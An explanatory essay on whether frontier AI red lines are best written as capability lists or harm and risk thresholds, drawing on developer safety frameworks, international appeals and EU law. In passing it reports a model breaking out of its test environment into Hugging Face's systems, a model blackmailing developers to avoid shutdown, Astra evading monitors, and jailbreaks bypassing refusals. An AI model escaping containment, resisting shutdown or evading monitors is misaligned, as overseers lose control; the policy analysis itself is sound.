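# Capability lists or harm effects as the basis for frontier AI red lines

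## What AI red lines are and the two ways to write them

An AI red line is a limit that a developer or state promises, or is obliged, not to cross. The debate is mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It centers on a fairly short list of fears, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a devastating cyberattack, or copying itself so that no one can shut it down.

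People who want AI red lines write them in two ways. Some name abilities that a model must not have. A capability list names forbidden abilities or fields one by one, and a capability threshold is a stated ability that triggers a duty once a model reaches it. Others set a harm threshold, which is a severity of outcome that nobody may cause or risk, such as a number of deaths or an amount of damage. The choice determines what an inspector has to look for and often how early a regulator can step in.

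### Trigger, evidence and consequence

An enforceable red line needs a trigger, evidence that the trigger has been met, and a consequence. In drink-driving law, the trigger is a stated concentration of alcohol in the blood, the evidence is a breath or blood test, and the consequence is a fine or the loss of a licence. Without the test, police would have only their opinion of who looked drunk, and the limit would be merely advisory if there were no penalty for exceeding it.

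Proposals for AI red lines tend to be most definite about the trigger. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (CeSIA and The Future Society, 2025) defines red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. CeSIA is the French Center for AI Safety, and The Future Society is an AI governance non-profit. Their definition covers only the trigger, but the two groups add that a treaty would also need auditable verification and an independent body to oversee it.

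Red-line proposals usually require developers to prove in advance that their systems will not cross the line. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, compares this with nuclear power, where an operator must show an extremely low probability of failure before starting a reactor. According to the post, though, developers of many current language models probably could not supply such proof.

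In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight other members of the Forum's council on the future of AI list ways to enforce red lines. Registration, licensing and certification apply before release, and fines and liability apply afterwards. They also include automatic shutdown when monitoring detects a violation.

A threshold is therefore only the first part of a red line, and many thresholds trigger mild consequences. Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy that states their thresholds and what they will do when a model reaches them. They often commit to more testing or stronger safeguards, and sometimes to halting development. For example, OpenAI's framework, as CeSIA and The Future Society quote it, commits the company to halt development of a model with a critical level of cyberattack skill until it has specified adequate safeguards.

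### Uses, behaviour, capabilities and outcomes

A red line's trigger can be a use, a behaviour, a capability or an outcome. In the case of a laboratory protocol for making a dangerous virus, a limit on uses forbids a person from obtaining the protocol from an AI system to make a weapon. A limit on behaviour forbids the system from giving the protocol to anyone. A limit on capability rules out a system that could produce the protocol at all. A limit on outcomes concerns the resulting epidemic, or the chance of one.

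Russell and the other council members, writing for the World Economic Forum, use cameras to illustrate the difference between limits on uses and limits on behaviour. The European Union's AI Act limits uses by restricting how people may use AI for video surveillance. A rule that an AI agent must never spy through webcams, even where spying would help with a legitimate request, limits behaviour. The council members expect authorities to enforce limits on uses mainly by punishing violators, as with most rules about human conduct. Limits on behaviour are also suited to design requirements, because an engineer can build them in.

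Behaviour and capability are easy to confuse. CeSIA and The Future Society do so when they explain AI behaviours as "what the AI systems can do". A model may be able to write out a virus protocol but refuse every request for it, in which case it complies with a limit on behaviour but breaches a limit on capability. The difference matters because people can get past the refusal and use the capability, either with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat a model's safety filters) or by removing the safeguards from a copy of the model.

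### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

The most convenient classification of thresholds comes from an issue brief that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, published in February 2025. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* covers three established types of threshold and one newer type.

Compute thresholds are based on the amount of computation used to train a model. They are easy to understand and measure, and when the brief was written, more computation had generally meant more capable models. But better algorithms let developers build dangerous systems with less computation, so a compute threshold can miss a small, harmful model while overloading evaluators with large, benign ones. The Forum recommends compute thresholds at most as a first filter.

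A capability threshold is defined by an ability that would pose an unacceptable risk if nobody took measures against it. The Forum's example is a system that can give clear instructions for synthesising highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. An ability is more directly related to the danger than the amount of computation is, and evaluators can test for it. But they cannot learn from the test alone how people will use the system after its release, which affects how much harm follows.

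A risk threshold combines a harm threshold with the highest probability of reaching it that a society or company will accept. Aviation regulators, for example, set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per hour of flight. They can do this because they have long flight records and understand how aircraft fail. For frontier AI, the Frontier Model Forum finds little historical data, a real possibility of unprecedented failures, and difficulty in modelling how people and institutions will respond. Someone also has to decide how much risk is tolerable, which is a moral and political question that cannot be settled by measurement. The Forum acknowledges that risk thresholds connect most directly to what society cares about, and says they could guide decisions better once there are reliable ways to estimate risk.

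The newer type is the outcome-based threshold, for which the Forum cites a policy Meta published the same month. A developer names the outcomes it will not tolerate, describes scenarios in which someone uses a model to cause them, and tests whether the model could "uniquely enable" a scenario. Help that an attacker could get just as well elsewhere does not count. This approach is close to a third position in the debate, which starts from a limit on harm and uses a model of how the harm would occur to calculate or argue for a capability threshold, called a derived threshold.

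By early 2025, capability thresholds were the most common type in safety frameworks, and the Forum called them an effective compromise. The Forum's members include companies that wrote some of these frameworks, so it was partly defending choices they had already made. Its practical reason is that risk is much harder to estimate than capability, and that argument can be judged separately from its members' interests.

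### One rule, written twice

A rule on biological weapons shows the difference. In its capability form, which follows the Forum's example, it might read:

> No developer may release a model that can give a person without laboratory training clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.

In its harm form it might read:

> No developer may release a model if the release adds more than one chance in 1,000 per year of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people or more.

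The figures in the second version are invented for illustration.

Under the capability form, an inspector tests what the model can do. She asks it questions, and biologists judge whether the answers are correct and complete enough for a beginner to follow. If she has the money, she can also watch beginners attempt a harmless substitute for the task. Russell and colleagues, at the World Economic Forum, count "advising on weapons of mass destruction" among the lines that are hard to define, because whether advice is effective depends on what the user already knows and intends. The inspector also has to decide whether to test the model with its safeguards on or off. Even with these difficulties, she needs only the model, the experts and some volunteers.

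Under the harm form, she needs more than those tests. She also needs the model's uplift, which is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task that comes from using the model, and a good deal of information about the outside world. Suppose that ten groups a year try to carry out such an attack, and each has a 0.01% chance of success without the model and a 0.03% chance with it. The uplift is 0.02 percentage points per group, so across ten groups the release adds about 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a successful attack, or one chance in 500, and the model fails. If only two groups a year try, the same model with identical test results adds one chance in 2,500 and passes.

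An inspector could not learn the number of groups by examining the model, and would have to get it from intelligence services or guess. Under the capability form, the model gets the same verdict in both cases, so that form is easier to apply but less sensitive to the actual danger.

A harm rule can also forbid causing the deaths, without mentioning risk. The inspector then investigates after an attack and has to establish that the model contributed to it. She may have better evidence, since the attack has left traces, but her investigation comes too late to save the people who died.

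### From Beijing to the Global Call

The best-known early list came out of the second meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an account from the research group FAR.AI, the participants included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. On the second day, the participants presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically.

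IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five red lines of more than one type. Its signatories described the list as non-exhaustive.

| Beijing line | What the line rules out | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | A system able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | Capability |
| Power seeking | A system taking actions that unduly increase its power and influence | Behaviour |
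| Assisting weapon development | A system substantially increasing people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violating the biological or chemical weapons conventions | Capability, in terms of uplift, with a legal test added |
| Cyberattacks | A system able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | Capability, with a harm threshold inside it |
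| Deception | A system able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other lines | Capability |

The cyberattack line differs from the other four, which name an ability or a kind of conduct and which an inspector could in principle apply without putting a monetary value on harm. To apply the cyberattack line, she must establish both that the system can run an attack unaided and that the attack would cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The signatories gave no figure for "serious". The size of the loss depends on the victim's defences as well as the system's skill, so the same system could cross the line when banks' defences are weak and no longer cross it once they improve.

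The red line on deception protects the tests used to check the other red lines, because a system that could hide its abilities from its testers would make those tests unreliable.

IDAIS also sketched the other two parts of a red line. Developers would have to use rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof to show that their systems will not cross the lines. Governments would register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds, and make access to global markets depend on whether a country's regulation passed an international audit.

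Two months later, at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty technology organisations signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and 27 countries and the European Union signed a ministerial statement on identifying risk thresholds. The companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable" (as quoted by CeSIA and The Future Society). This clause refers to risk but doesn't specify a level of harm or a probability. Each company could therefore define its thresholds by capability, and most of those that published frameworks did.

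CeSIA and The Future Society launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people signed it at launch, and more than 300 have now signed. The signatories urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, with red lines already in operation and robust means of enforcing them. CeSIA and The Future Society also suggest more modest next steps for the end of 2026, such as a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing ministers to launch them.

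The campaign endorses no particular red line, and its examples cover most of the types above. For instance, a ban on handing nuclear launch decisions to AI limits uses, while a ban on systems that can replicate themselves without authorisation limits capability. The organisers report that the same six fields came up at each of six workshops they held: CBRN uplift (help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. They see potential convergence in this, but it is convergence on subjects among people the campaign brought together, and it doesn't settle where to draw the line in each field.

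### The position in late 2026

Political support grew quickly in September 2026. On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree on red lines. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Türk gave two examples of AI that is "too powerful": a system that escapes its testing environment, and one that blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off. Türk treated both behaviours as signs of excessive capability, and neither depends on anyone having been harmed. In July OpenAI had already confirmed a case of the first, in which one of its models broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

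Two weeks later, 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, issued a joint appeal (full text in President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They asked UN members to consider founding an international body that would write standards, make verification possible and call governments together "when capability thresholds are crossed". The leaders therefore chose capability as the trigger, but they did not specify the thresholds or any consequence of crossing one beyond a meeting of governments.

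Neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories. The next day, President Trump told the General Assembly that his government completely opposed any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

On 24 September the organisers of the Global Call, together with the group AI Safety Connect, narrowed their demand. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) calls on governments to limit recursive self-improvement until developers can do it safely. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems improve themselves and each improvement speeds up the next. This is close to the first of the Beijing lines. The signatories object that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits. They ask governments to turn those limits into a common threshold that independent bodies verify, and to open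 negotiations at once.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), from the 9 November meeting in Paris, commits nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Developers promise mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training. The signatories also see value in sharing information about serious incidents and other "precursor signals of serious harm", which would let a duty begin before any damage occurs. But the declaration sets no shared limit on risk, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

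The latest appeal came on 23 November 2026, little more than five weeks before the Global Call's deadline. At the close of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (by November 2027), according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). But allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) describes this as a request to begin discussions.

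## The case for listing capabilities

Leading developers had built their safety frameworks around capability thresholds well before the 22 leaders took up the idea in September 2026. Supporters argue that evaluators can test a model for a capability before release, when the company can still withhold it. They also argue that a capability is a property of the model rather than its surroundings, so testers in London and Nairobi should get the same result, without having to estimate how many people will attempt an attack.

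Testing before release matters most for irreversible harms. Aviation became safe largely because investigators learned from crashes. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that some AI harms, such as an attack with an AI-enabled biological weapon, could be too large or permanent to allow that kind of learning.

The claim that a capability belongs to the model is only roughly true, because a model can do more with a web browser, a code interpreter or a better prompt. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, lists as one of those elements an intention to run tests that do not underestimate a model's full capabilities. Evaluators therefore measure the model together with the best tools they can give it. They can set up those conditions in a laboratory,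 but not the outside conditions that affect harm, such as the number of terrorists in the world.

### How a field gets onto the list

A capability list begins with a choice of fields. OpenAI has published an unusually explicit rule for choosing them, in version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company tracks three fields: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A field has to meet five criteria, and The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that meeting four is not enough. In paraphrase, they are:

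- *Plausible*: OpenAI can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: evaluators can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- *Severe*: the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- *Net new*: people could not already bring about the outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available before frontier AI (OpenAI suggests 2021 as the reference year).
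- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to repair it.

The capability list therefore contains a harm threshold. The threshold has its own criterion and also shapes the others, since the causal path has to lead to severe harm and the tests have to track that harm. Similarly, legislators consider deaths when they set a speed limit, but the police then measure only speed.

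Someone who prefers harm thresholds could argue, largely correctly, that the harm limit is the real red line and the capability is a proxy for it. Still, the people who write the list need much less information than a risk threshold would require. They have to judge whether a successful attack could kill thousands, but not how likely one is in a given year.

People can still disagree about which capabilities meet the criteria. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, also tracked persuasion, but the company removed that category in April 2025. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit the criteria, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was not convinced. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepted that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion,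 but did not think this excused OpenAI. The post quoted the old Critical threshold, which described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

Both sides have a point, because they are applying the criteria to different levels of the same ability. A chatbot that writes somewhat better political advertisements does slow and diffuse damage, which fails the last criterion, while a model that could persuade nearly anybody of nearly anything would surely meet the severity criterion. OpenAI applies its criteria to whole fields, and a single field can include both levels of ability.

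### Writing the threshold

Once a developer has chosen a field, it has to say how much ability is too much. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) sets four thresholds, two of them for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower of these two if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

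The higher one concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier. Footnotes describe a well-resourced team as having, for example, millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top programmes, and explain that "few" means something like hundreds. The weapons could cause events at least comparable to COVID-19, so this definition also includes a severity of harm.

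Another of Anthropic's footnotes sets the baseline as what the team could do in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI similarly uses a novice's chances with the tools of 2021. If evaluators compared a model with whatever else was currently available, as in the "uniquely enable" test that Meta adopted, each dangerous release by a competitor would make the next model look less dangerous. A fixed baseline keeps the threshold constant, but it becomes more artificial every year because testers need people who can work as if AI had not advanced since the baseline year.

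Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend, is harder to reconcile with the idea that a capability belongs to the model, because it depends partly on how the model is used. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for acting alone and for subterfuge, so that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The same model could meet this description inside an AI company, where it might influence the training of its successors, but not when answering questions for a furniture shop. Anthropic accordingly labels the column containing this threshold "Capability or usage threshold".

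The remaining threshold is for systems that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. Anthropic has reworded it twice since February 2026. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, the field in which OpenAI's list had its hardest test.

### From test to release: OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI sets two levels in each field. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must put adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open new routes, and the safeguards must also cover its development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

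On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model then in development. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI took these steps without waiting for proof that Astra had reached the Critical level.

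OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further testing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in the model's training data, the evaluators built a new set from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered and used two zero-days. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It escaped the browser's sandbox when the browser opened a file, and on the operating system it went from an ordinary user account to full control. On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold.

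OpenAI released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning. By then it had trained the model to refuse 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It relied on separate filters and monitoring to catch requests that the model didn't refuse. At first, it also limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

Much of this supports the case for lists. Evaluators found the ability before release, without waiting for an attack or estimating how many hackers there are in the world. The response also required substantial computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models.

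But the list did not prompt all of OpenAI's precautions. OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks to harden its systems, in response to the July break-in at Hugging Face. The model responsible was not Astra, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. A duty that depends on a capability assessment may not take effect if the assessment is too low.

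It is also doubtful that Critical is a red line in the Global Call's sense of an outright prohibition. OpenAI treated it as a threshold it could cross with good enough safeguards, and decided for itself that its safeguards were good enough. Yet OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, acknowledges that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. When testers instructed Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

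OpenAI plans to revise the framework to cover training and deployment together and to better reflect what future models can do. OpenAI still applied Version 2 to Astra.

### A weaker promise to stop

Anthropic has kept its thresholds but changed what happens when a model reaches them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

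The February 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic recommends that, for each threshold, developers make a strong argument that their safeguards will hold, but it says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. It reasons that if one company pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

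Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. It will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make a good case for safety, it will also delay if necessary to match their safeguards. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months.

This is a serious retreat, but it isn't really an argument against capability thresholds, because a company that had promised not to exceed a certain risk of mass death would face just as much competitive pressure. Anthropic thinks third parties should decide which developers have to make a case for safety and whether the case is adequate.

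### Lists in European law

The EU has legislated by list twice, in different ways. Article 5 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, prohibits eight practices:

- manipulating people through subliminal or deceptive techniques;
- exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty;
- social scoring;
- predicting that a person will commit a crime from profiling alone;
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping;
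- inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons;
- sorting people by biometric data to infer traits such as race or religion;
- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places, with exceptions.

Article 5 restricts uses of AI, so it is a precedent for lists more than for capability thresholds. It does show why naming banned practices is attractive. A regulator who finds a company scraping faces indiscriminately for a recognition database does not have to prove that anyone suffered, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the bans on manipulation and on exploiting people's weaknesses apply only where the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The legislators evidently thought those practices were too close to ordinary advertising to ban outright, so they added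 a harm test to distinguish the two.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is closer to the developers' frameworks. Companies may sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. For each, they must define tiers of risk by model capabilities and may add estimates of risk, which is similar to the approach the Frontier Model Forum favours.

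Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is another list of this kind. Its thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels, and in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion, the company added one for harmful manipulation. The lists overlap less than one might expect:

| Field | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | EU Code (July 2025) |
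|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | No separate entry |
| Misaligned AI or loss of control | Under study only | Yes | Yes, in exploratory form | Yes |
| Manipulation | Removed in 2025 | No | Yes | Yes |

Only chemical and biological weapons appear on every list as a separate field with a firm commitment. An international agreement could start there, but the other rows show how much a list depends on who wrote it. Even OpenAI has two lists, because it published a separate governance framework in May 2026 to meet European and Californian rules, and this one does cover harmful manipulation.

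Law can also make companies' own capability lists enforceable. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues observe that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The answer depends on how precisely the company wrote its framework.

### How precise the frameworks are

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI tried to measure this in December 2025. They scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. They scored written commitments, not what companies do in practice, and they acknowledge that the scoring involves judgement.

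Scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best company on every criterion would have scored 54%. The assessment covers thresholds mainly in its part on analysing and evaluating risk, where the median was 17% and this hypothetical company would have scored 39%, its lowest score across the four parts. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition.

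They wanted a developer to start by stating a risk threshold. The developer would then choose a measurable sign of danger, pair it with a measurable standard of protection, and use a risk model to show that the pair keeps risk below the threshold. The developer should also include a safety margin, because abilities can appear unexpectedly.

That standard is a little unfair to capability lists. It is based on the assumption that a framework should begin with a tolerated level of risk, so a company scores lower even if it left one out on purpose because it did not believe anyone could estimate the risk.

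The complaint about undefined words is harder to dismiss. Capability thresholds are attractive mainly because outsiders can check them, but an outsider can't check "significantly help" unless someone defines how much help is significant. Anthropic's policy still contains that phrase. Anthropic's first-place score also offers little reassurance now, because it was for the version before the February rewrite.

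### Lines in the wrong place

A precise red line can still be in the wrong place. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model that could write passable paragraphs, because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a leading campaigner for red lines who heads CeSIA and helped to organise the Global Call, now thinks that trying to ban models at the level of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, would probably have been a mistake. He considers the caution reasonable given the evidence at the time, but wants to avoid raising false alarms too early.

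OpenAI's present criteria would probably have prevented this mistake. Fake news and spam are real harms, but nobody could plausibly have traced a path from GPT-2 to thousands of deaths, and people can filter spam. This weakens the purest form of the argument for listing capabilities, though, because keeping GPT-2 off the list requires a judgement about harm.

The criteria are less useful for setting the threshold within a field that belongs on the list. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability of a model to copy itself and keep running without human help. The company tested for this ability with tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, according to its account of its first year under the policy. In October 2024 it concluded that abilities at this level did not call for stronger safeguards. It turned the threshold into a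 checkpoint, which would prompt further evaluation and faster preparation but no automatic upgrade of safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it developed a better sense of the threats.

The Beijing signatories had put autonomous replication first on their list seven months earlier. Anthropic decided that its own threshold was too low, not that the signatories were wrong to fear this capability. But a treaty that had copied Anthropic's first test would probably forbid every leading model today.

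How much this matters depends on the harm done by drawing a line too early or too late. An early line delays useful models, including ones that help defenders find flaws before attackers do, and leaves the public somewhat less patient with the next warning. For biological weapons, a late line might permit an epidemic, which is so much worse that a fairly early line seems right. An early line is less obviously right for cyberattacks, because attackers and defenders use the same skills and victims can usually rebuild.

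### Who may move the line

Supporters of capability lists reply that a misplaced red line can be moved. Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026, faster than any treaty could be amended, and the changes included new wording for its threshold on novel weapons.

But a developer can also move a red line because its next model is about to cross it. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. They point out that outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from backsliding unless the company publishes a log of its changes and the reasons for them.

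Under Anthropic's published procedure, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the company's public mission. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced OpenAI's current framework, warned that the company might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. At both companies, the people who make the final decision are responsible for an organisation that wants to release the model.

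In the EU, no developer can loosen the list in Article 5 of the AI Act on its own. The European Commission has to consider every year whether the list needs amending, but an amendment needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. However, legislation can be slow. The AI Act took about three years to pass, which is longer than Anthropic's first autonomy threshold lasted.

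Under a treaty, governments could agree on the fields of capability, which change slowly, and an independent technical body could set and adjust the thresholds within them. Since the temptation is mostly to loosen thresholds, the treaty could let the body tighten one immediately but require it to publish its evidence and get governments' consent before loosening one.

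## The case for defining red lines by severity of harm

Supporters of harm thresholds argue that capabilities matter because of the harm they could cause. Governments worry about a model that can explain how to culture a dangerous virus because people might die, and they would have little reason to test for that ability if nobody could. It therefore seems natural to define the red line by the harm and leave developers to work out which capabilities could cause it.

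A harm threshold also covers dangers that nobody thought to list. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, so a model that talked thousands of people into harming themselves would not cross a threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework by doing so. It would still breach a rule against causing thousands of deaths.

Supporters also expect a harm threshold to last longer than a capability threshold, because a thousand deaths will be just as bad however capable models become. Anthropic downgraded its first capability threshold for autonomous replication after about a year.

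*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) adds some practical arguments for limits based on harm. Regulators can measure different dangers in the same units, such as expected deaths, and set the same limit for cyberattacks as for biological weapons. Two capability thresholds might permit very different amounts of risk without anyone noticing. A company that sets its limit before it has a finished model and a release date will find it harder to decide later that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable. Because the limit lets the company choose its safeguards, the company has a reason to look for better and cheaper ones.

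Their support is qualified because they think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to base release decisions on. For now, they would have companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, set with the help of risk thresholds.

### The parts of a risk threshold

In symbols, the kind of risk threshold that Koessler and colleagues describe looks like this:

> P(harm of severity S or worse, within period T) ≤ p

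In the earlier example of a rule on biological attacks, S was 1,000 deaths, T was one year and p was 1 in 1,000. Someone has to choose each value, and the choices affect one another.

The severity S can be a number of deaths or injuries, or a financial loss. It can also be an event that tends to precede harm, such as a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon. Experts can usually estimate the chance of such an event more easily than the chance of 1,000 deaths, but it is even harder to decide what chance of the event a society should tolerate than what chance of the deaths.

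Regulators often set lower probability limits for more severe harms. The Dutch limit for nuclear accidents that kill 10 people is a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000. For accidents that kill 100 people it is 1 in 10 million, and for those that kill 1,000 it is 1 in a billion. Each tenfold increase in deaths makes the limit a hundred times stricter, so under the Dutch rule one accident with 1,000 deaths counts as far worse than a hundred accidents with 10 deaths each.

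The period T is an hour of flight in aviation and a year of reactor operation in nuclear power. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months might suit AI companies, but they note that terrorists may need several years to develop a biological weapon. A one-year period could miss an attack that terrorists began with a model's help in 2026 and completed in 2029.

A limit's strictness also depends on how many kinds of disaster it covers. American rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. Since 2016 the rules have set a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, about the same as the three old limits added together. By the same logic, a limit of one in 1,000 for AI-assisted biological attacks alone is looser than a limit of one in 1,000 for all kinds of AI catastrophe combined.

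Finally, the limit can apply to the total probability of a disaster or only to the part that a model adds. For dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer the added part:

> P(harm with the model) − P(harm without it) ≤ p

The proposal uses the absolute difference between the probability of harm with AI and without it, because percentages can mislead. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. For a danger that only AI creates, such as a system escaping human control, the probability without AI is zero.

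If a rule limits only the risk each developer adds, to less than one chance in 1,000, ten developers could together add almost one in 100 without breaking it. Choosing the baseline is also a problem, as it is for capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies include their competitors' expected models in the baseline, each might behave recklessly partly because it thinks the others will. A government could cap the total risk and give each developer a share, but it would then have to decide the shares.

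### One failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation has the best-known risk threshold. In 1988, the US Federal Aviation Administration published guidance that the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year would take more than 300,000 years to fly a billion hours, so no manufacturer can prove that it meets the standard just by flying a prototype.

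Engineers build the estimate from the parts instead. Suppose a control system fails once in 100,000 flight hours, and an aircraft carries two that fail independently. Both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, a tenth as often as the standard allows. Engineers can estimate the failure rate of a single system because airlines have used similar parts for a long time and investigators have examined the ones that broke.

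Frontier AI has no long safety record, partly because developers replace their models every few months. Developers have plenty of data on everyday use, but it reveals little about catastrophes that have never happened. Koessler and colleagues add that researchers have a poor understanding of how AI systems work and why they fail. Risk estimates therefore depend on modelling and expert judgement.

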